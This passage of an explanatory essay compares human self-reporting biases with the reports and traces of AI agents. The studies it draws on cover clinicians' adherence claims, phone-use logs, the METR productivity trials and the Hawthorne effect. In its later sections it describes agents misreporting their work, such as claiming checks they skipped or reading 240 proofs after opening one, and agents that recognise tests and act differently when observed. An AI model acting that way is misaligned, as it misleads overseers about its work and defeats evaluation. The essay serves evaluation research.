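| Voluntary reports | 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Staff reported only 4 of the 393 harms, including only 2 of the 33 in the three most severe categories. Reporting systems often concentrate on serious events, which can't explain why staff reported so few of the severe harms. An absence of reports would not have shown that a hospital's patients were safe.

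Record review wasn't complete either. The counts for the three methods add up to 393, so Classen and colleagues apparently credited each harm to a single method. If no two methods actually found the same harm, record review missed 39 harms that the others detected, including four of the eight in which the patient died. The recall of 94.9% also leaves out any harm that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues note that studies using direct observation consistently find more harm than studies of records.

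The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. They also defined harm broadly and didn't ask whether it was preventable. A narrower definition would probably have reduced the total, but it is unlikely to have closed the gap between 354 and 4.

### Operations on video and on paper

A video of an operation can show how much the surgeon's written report leaves out. *Video Documentation in Thyroidectomy and an Evaluation of Operative Notes* compares the written notes and videos of 15 thyroid operations. The notes had an average score of 47.5 for completeness, and the videos scored 83.9.

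A video can also miss things that a surgeon would write down. *Imaging for Quality Control*, a pilot study of bowel cancer surgery, compared videos of new operations with the notes from earlier ones and measured how often each type of record contained adequate information about a step.

| Step | Notes on earlier operations | Video of new operations | Video and notes of new operations |
|---|---|---|---|
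| Inserting the tubes for the instruments under camera view | 31% | 80% | 93% |
| Inspecting the liver | 31% | 93% | 93% |
| Inspecting the tumour | 53% | 53% | 80% |
| Controlling the blood vessels | 73% | 40% | 65% |

The notes were significantly better than the video on control of the blood vessels. On some other steps, the new operations' notes filled gaps in the video. Blackwell's theorem can't rank two such records. The percentages for single steps are rough, since most are based on about 15 filmed operations. Some of the difference may also come from comparing different operations.

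When someone writes a report also affects what it contains. *A comparison between real-time intraoperative voice dictation and the operative report* covers 79 gallbladder removals at four Dutch centres. The surgeons dictated the essential steps as they worked and wrote their usual report afterwards. The dictation adequately described how they had freed the duct and artery on all sides in 61.0% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the written report. But the written report more often adequately described cutting the duct (100% against 77.9%) and removing the gallbladder from the liver (98.7% against 68.8%). Overall, neither was significantly more adequate.

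An agent's reasoning text and its final report differ in timing in a similar way, so an evaluator might also find different omissions in each. But all three surgical studies scored whether a record contained enough information, which doesn't establish that the information was true. A surgeon could write a complete but false note, just as an agent can report an eligibility check it never made.

### What clinicians say they do

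In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (1999), Adams, Soumerai and colleagues looked for inaccuracy as well as omission in clinicians' self-reports. They found 326 studies of whether clinicians followed official guidelines, but only ten allowed a fair comparison between what clinicians said they did and another measure of what they did. Those ten studies covered 37 practices, such as screening for cancer and prescribing drugs after a heart attack.

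In 87% of the comparisons, clinicians overstated how often they followed the guidelines, and the median overestimate was 27 percentage points. With an overestimate of that size, clinicians who screened half of their eligible patients would report screening 77% of them.

Most of the other measures came from medical, billing or prescription records. These records can exaggerate the gap, because a doctor may examine a patient without writing it down. But clinicians also overstated their adherence in studies that didn't depend on their notes. In one, researchers used drug sales and actors posing as patients to check how pharmacists treated diarrhoea. The pharmacists had overstated their adherence on all four practices examined.

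Adams and colleagues suspect that clinicians report what they know they ought to do. Two of the five comparisons without an overestimate fit this explanation, because they involved general practitioners who probably didn't know the guidelines, but both come from a single study, so they are weak support. The explanation would also fit the refund agent, which can take a correct-sounding report from its instructions whether or not it checked eligibility.

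Clinicians often misjudge how well they work. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 20 comparisons between self-ratings and outside measures. In 13 of them, the two had little or no relationship, or an inverse one. When 93 doctors, nurses and physician assistants practised injecting a model knee, the more confident ones tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). In several studies, the least skilled people judged themselves least accurately.

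In one of the studies, participants rated work they had just finished, much as an agent does when it reports on a task. Twelve trainee doctors assessed a simulated patient for dementia, then rated themselves on the same form that their supervisors used. They agreed with the supervisors on six of seven general ratings and on none of 17 specific ones. The study was tiny and included no statistical test of the specific items, but it suggests that people can have a fair impression of how a task went and still be wrong about the details. Coding agents can also be right about the details and wrong about the overall result. The agent that reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong place had correctly described its 225 passing tests.

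Training may make self-reports more accurate. Davis and colleagues cite a study in which training brought hospital staff's accounts of how they washed their hands closer to what observers saw. In the knee study, though, training only slightly improved the match between participants' confidence and their skill, and they remained overconfident.

### Phone use and memory

People are inaccurate about how long they use their phones, even though they have less obvious reasons to misstate this than clinicians, who may have reasons to present their work favourably. The meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that measured people's use of phones, social media and other digital media both by asking them and by logging it with software.

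Parry and colleagues compared people's reports of their digital media use with logs of that use. Across 44 studies, the correlation between the two was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. They also examined 49 comparisons between average reported use and average logged use. The averages were within 5% of each other in only three comparisons. People overestimated their use in 23 and underestimated it in 23.

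Parry and colleagues attribute much of this to memory. People use media often, in short bursts and alongside other activities, so they find it hard to recall and add up the individual occasions. Their errors went both ways, whereas clinicians' errors mostly favoured the clinicians. This is what one would expect if social pressure mattered more for clinicians and poor memory mattered more for media users, although neither review was designed to test this.

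Averaging many reports partly cancels out errors that go in both directions, but it doesn't remove a shared tendency to overstate. But Parry and colleagues warn that the errors in reports of media use may not be random. Some studies found that accuracy depended on how much people used media, and one found that it depended on their well-being. A researcher who relied on reports to study how phones affect well-being could therefore find a misleading relationship.

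The logs have faults too. Some count an app running in the background as active use, and others don't cover every device. Parry and colleagues still consider logs more reliable than memory, but they want researchers to test the logging tools as well as the questionnaires.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Some questions can't be answered with either a report or a log. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task.

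The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

The developers' measured times were partly their own reports, because they recorded how long each task took. They also recorded their screens, according to The Decoder. They could say how long a task had taken, but measuring the effect of AI also required knowing how long the same task would have taken without it. Watching them instead of asking them wouldn't have provided that information, even with a perfect recording of the work. METR obtained it by comparing randomly assigned tasks.

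METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, but the results were harder to interpret. The second trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the condition without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger. Lower pay may also have discouraged participation.

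Measuring time had become harder as well. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. In its February 2026 progress report, METR mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as one alternative. The transcripts could show what the agents did, but METR would still need to estimate how the work would have gone without the agents.

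METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR expected this difference, because AI leads people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very valuable.

The higher answers appear inflated. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the first trial and had corrected their estimates, but they may have overcorrected or had less suitable work.

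### How observation changes behaviour

The first METR trial shows the value of measurement, but measurement can also change the work being measured. Adams and colleagues excluded studies based on filmed consultations because clinicians may act differently than usual when they know they are being watched. Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect.

Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used electronic counters to record each use of a hospital's soap and gel dispensers (*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system*). Staff used the dispensers much more often when an auditor was in sight. An auditor could therefore have recorded every action correctly and still given the hospital too favourable a picture of hand washing on an ordinary day.

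More supervision would improve hand washing only while a supervisor was present. The counters recorded behaviour at all hours, but unlike a human observer, they couldn't detect whether a nurse cleaned their hands properly or at the right moment.

### Judging a decision after seeing the result

Even accurate observation can lead to a poor judgement if the observer knows how things turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this with examples such as a doctor who decides to go ahead with a heart operation that carries a known risk of death. Some descriptions ended with a successful operation and others with the patient's death. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the operation succeeded, although the doctor had the same information when deciding. When asked, participants generally said that the result should not affect their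 ratings.

A good result can be evidence of a good decision if the decision-maker knew something the judge doesn't. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving participants all the relevant information the doctor had.

A judge that reads an agent's full trace usually sees the result as well. If the judge has the same bias, it may excuse a skipped eligibility check because the refund turned out to be correct, or find fault with sound steps because an unpredictable server failure made the run fail. Developers can test for this by giving a judge two traces that start with the same steps but end differently, and asking it to rate only the shared steps. They can also hide the ending until the judge has assessed the steps, though the judge will then miss faults that only later results reveal.

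In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested whether people do better when they have to justify their method or when they answer only for the result. Participants estimated quantities from several clues. Having to justify the method improved estimates when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but gave no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. People can more easily explain and check a rule that treats each clue separately.

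In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues studied a long forecasting tournament. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their reasoning, but the second group shared more useful knowledge with others. People held accountable for both made more accurate forecasts than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

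These findings are consistent with the limits of step-by-step approval in training AI agents. When a task calls for judgement that is hard to put into rules, requiring each step to be justifiable may favour the steps that are easiest to defend, much as Prat's experts chose the action that made them look competent.

### What carries over to AI agents

An agent's trace is in some ways a better record than any of these researchers had. Clinicians write many of the notes that hospital reviewers use, so an event that a clinician doesn't notice or mention may leave no evidence. The scaffold logs an agent's tool calls automatically, at almost no extra cost, and as reliably at the end of a long run as at the start.

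But a hospital record also shows some of what happened to the patient later, whereas a trace ends with the run. If the agent tells a customer that the shop accepts only one return a year, the harm occurs weeks later, when the customer throws away a faulty product instead of sending it back. To detect this kind of harm, a company would have to connect the trace with later complaints, reversed payments or repeat requests. Like an antidote in a patient's record, these could serve as triggers that give a reviewer a reason to open a particular trace.

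Triggers would also reduce the amount of text that judges have to read. Classen and colleagues achieved high recall by having reviewers look for specific signs, which cost less than the exhaustive reading in earlier studies. Sauron, a judge, also saved money by searching agents' traces instead of reading them whole. But the method works only for faults that leave a sign. Reviewers can find many overdoses by looking for an antidote, for example, but an agent that skips a check on a valid refund leaves no particular sign afterward.

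The explanations for human error apply less well to agents. People can forget how often they picked up their phone, but an agent can often reread its earlier tool calls before it writes a report. Poor recall is therefore a less convincing explanation when an agent claims to have read 240 proofs after opening one, though it may still play a part in runs too long for the model to read at once. An agent also has no career to protect, although training that rewards favourable reports could have a similar effect. The 27-point overestimate among clinicians can't be used to estimate how often agents overclaim, because that rate depends on the model, the task and the training.

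Observation can change an agent's behaviour too. A nurse reacts to seeing an auditor in the corridor, whereas an agent may infer that it is being tested from details of the task, such as a customer name or web address that looks invented. This inference appears in some models' reasoning. Hiding the observer therefore doesn't help if the task still looks artificial.

The dispenser counters suggest a better approach, which is to keep the same records in ordinary use as in tests and compare the two. Suppose an agent makes the eligibility check in 99% of test runs and 90% of real ones. The real cases could be harder, or the agent could be recognising the test, but either way the test result is too favourable. The company would need to read traces of real customers' requests to discover this, which raises privacy questions that a simulated desk avoids.

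Evaluators can then investigate the cause with an experiment that would be impossible with people. METR had to compare different tasks because a developer can't solve the same problem for the first time twice. With an agent, an evaluator can restore the environment, remove the details that made the request look like a test, and run it again without the agent remembering the first attempt. If the agent skips the check more often without those details over many such pairs of runs, the details were affecting its behaviour.
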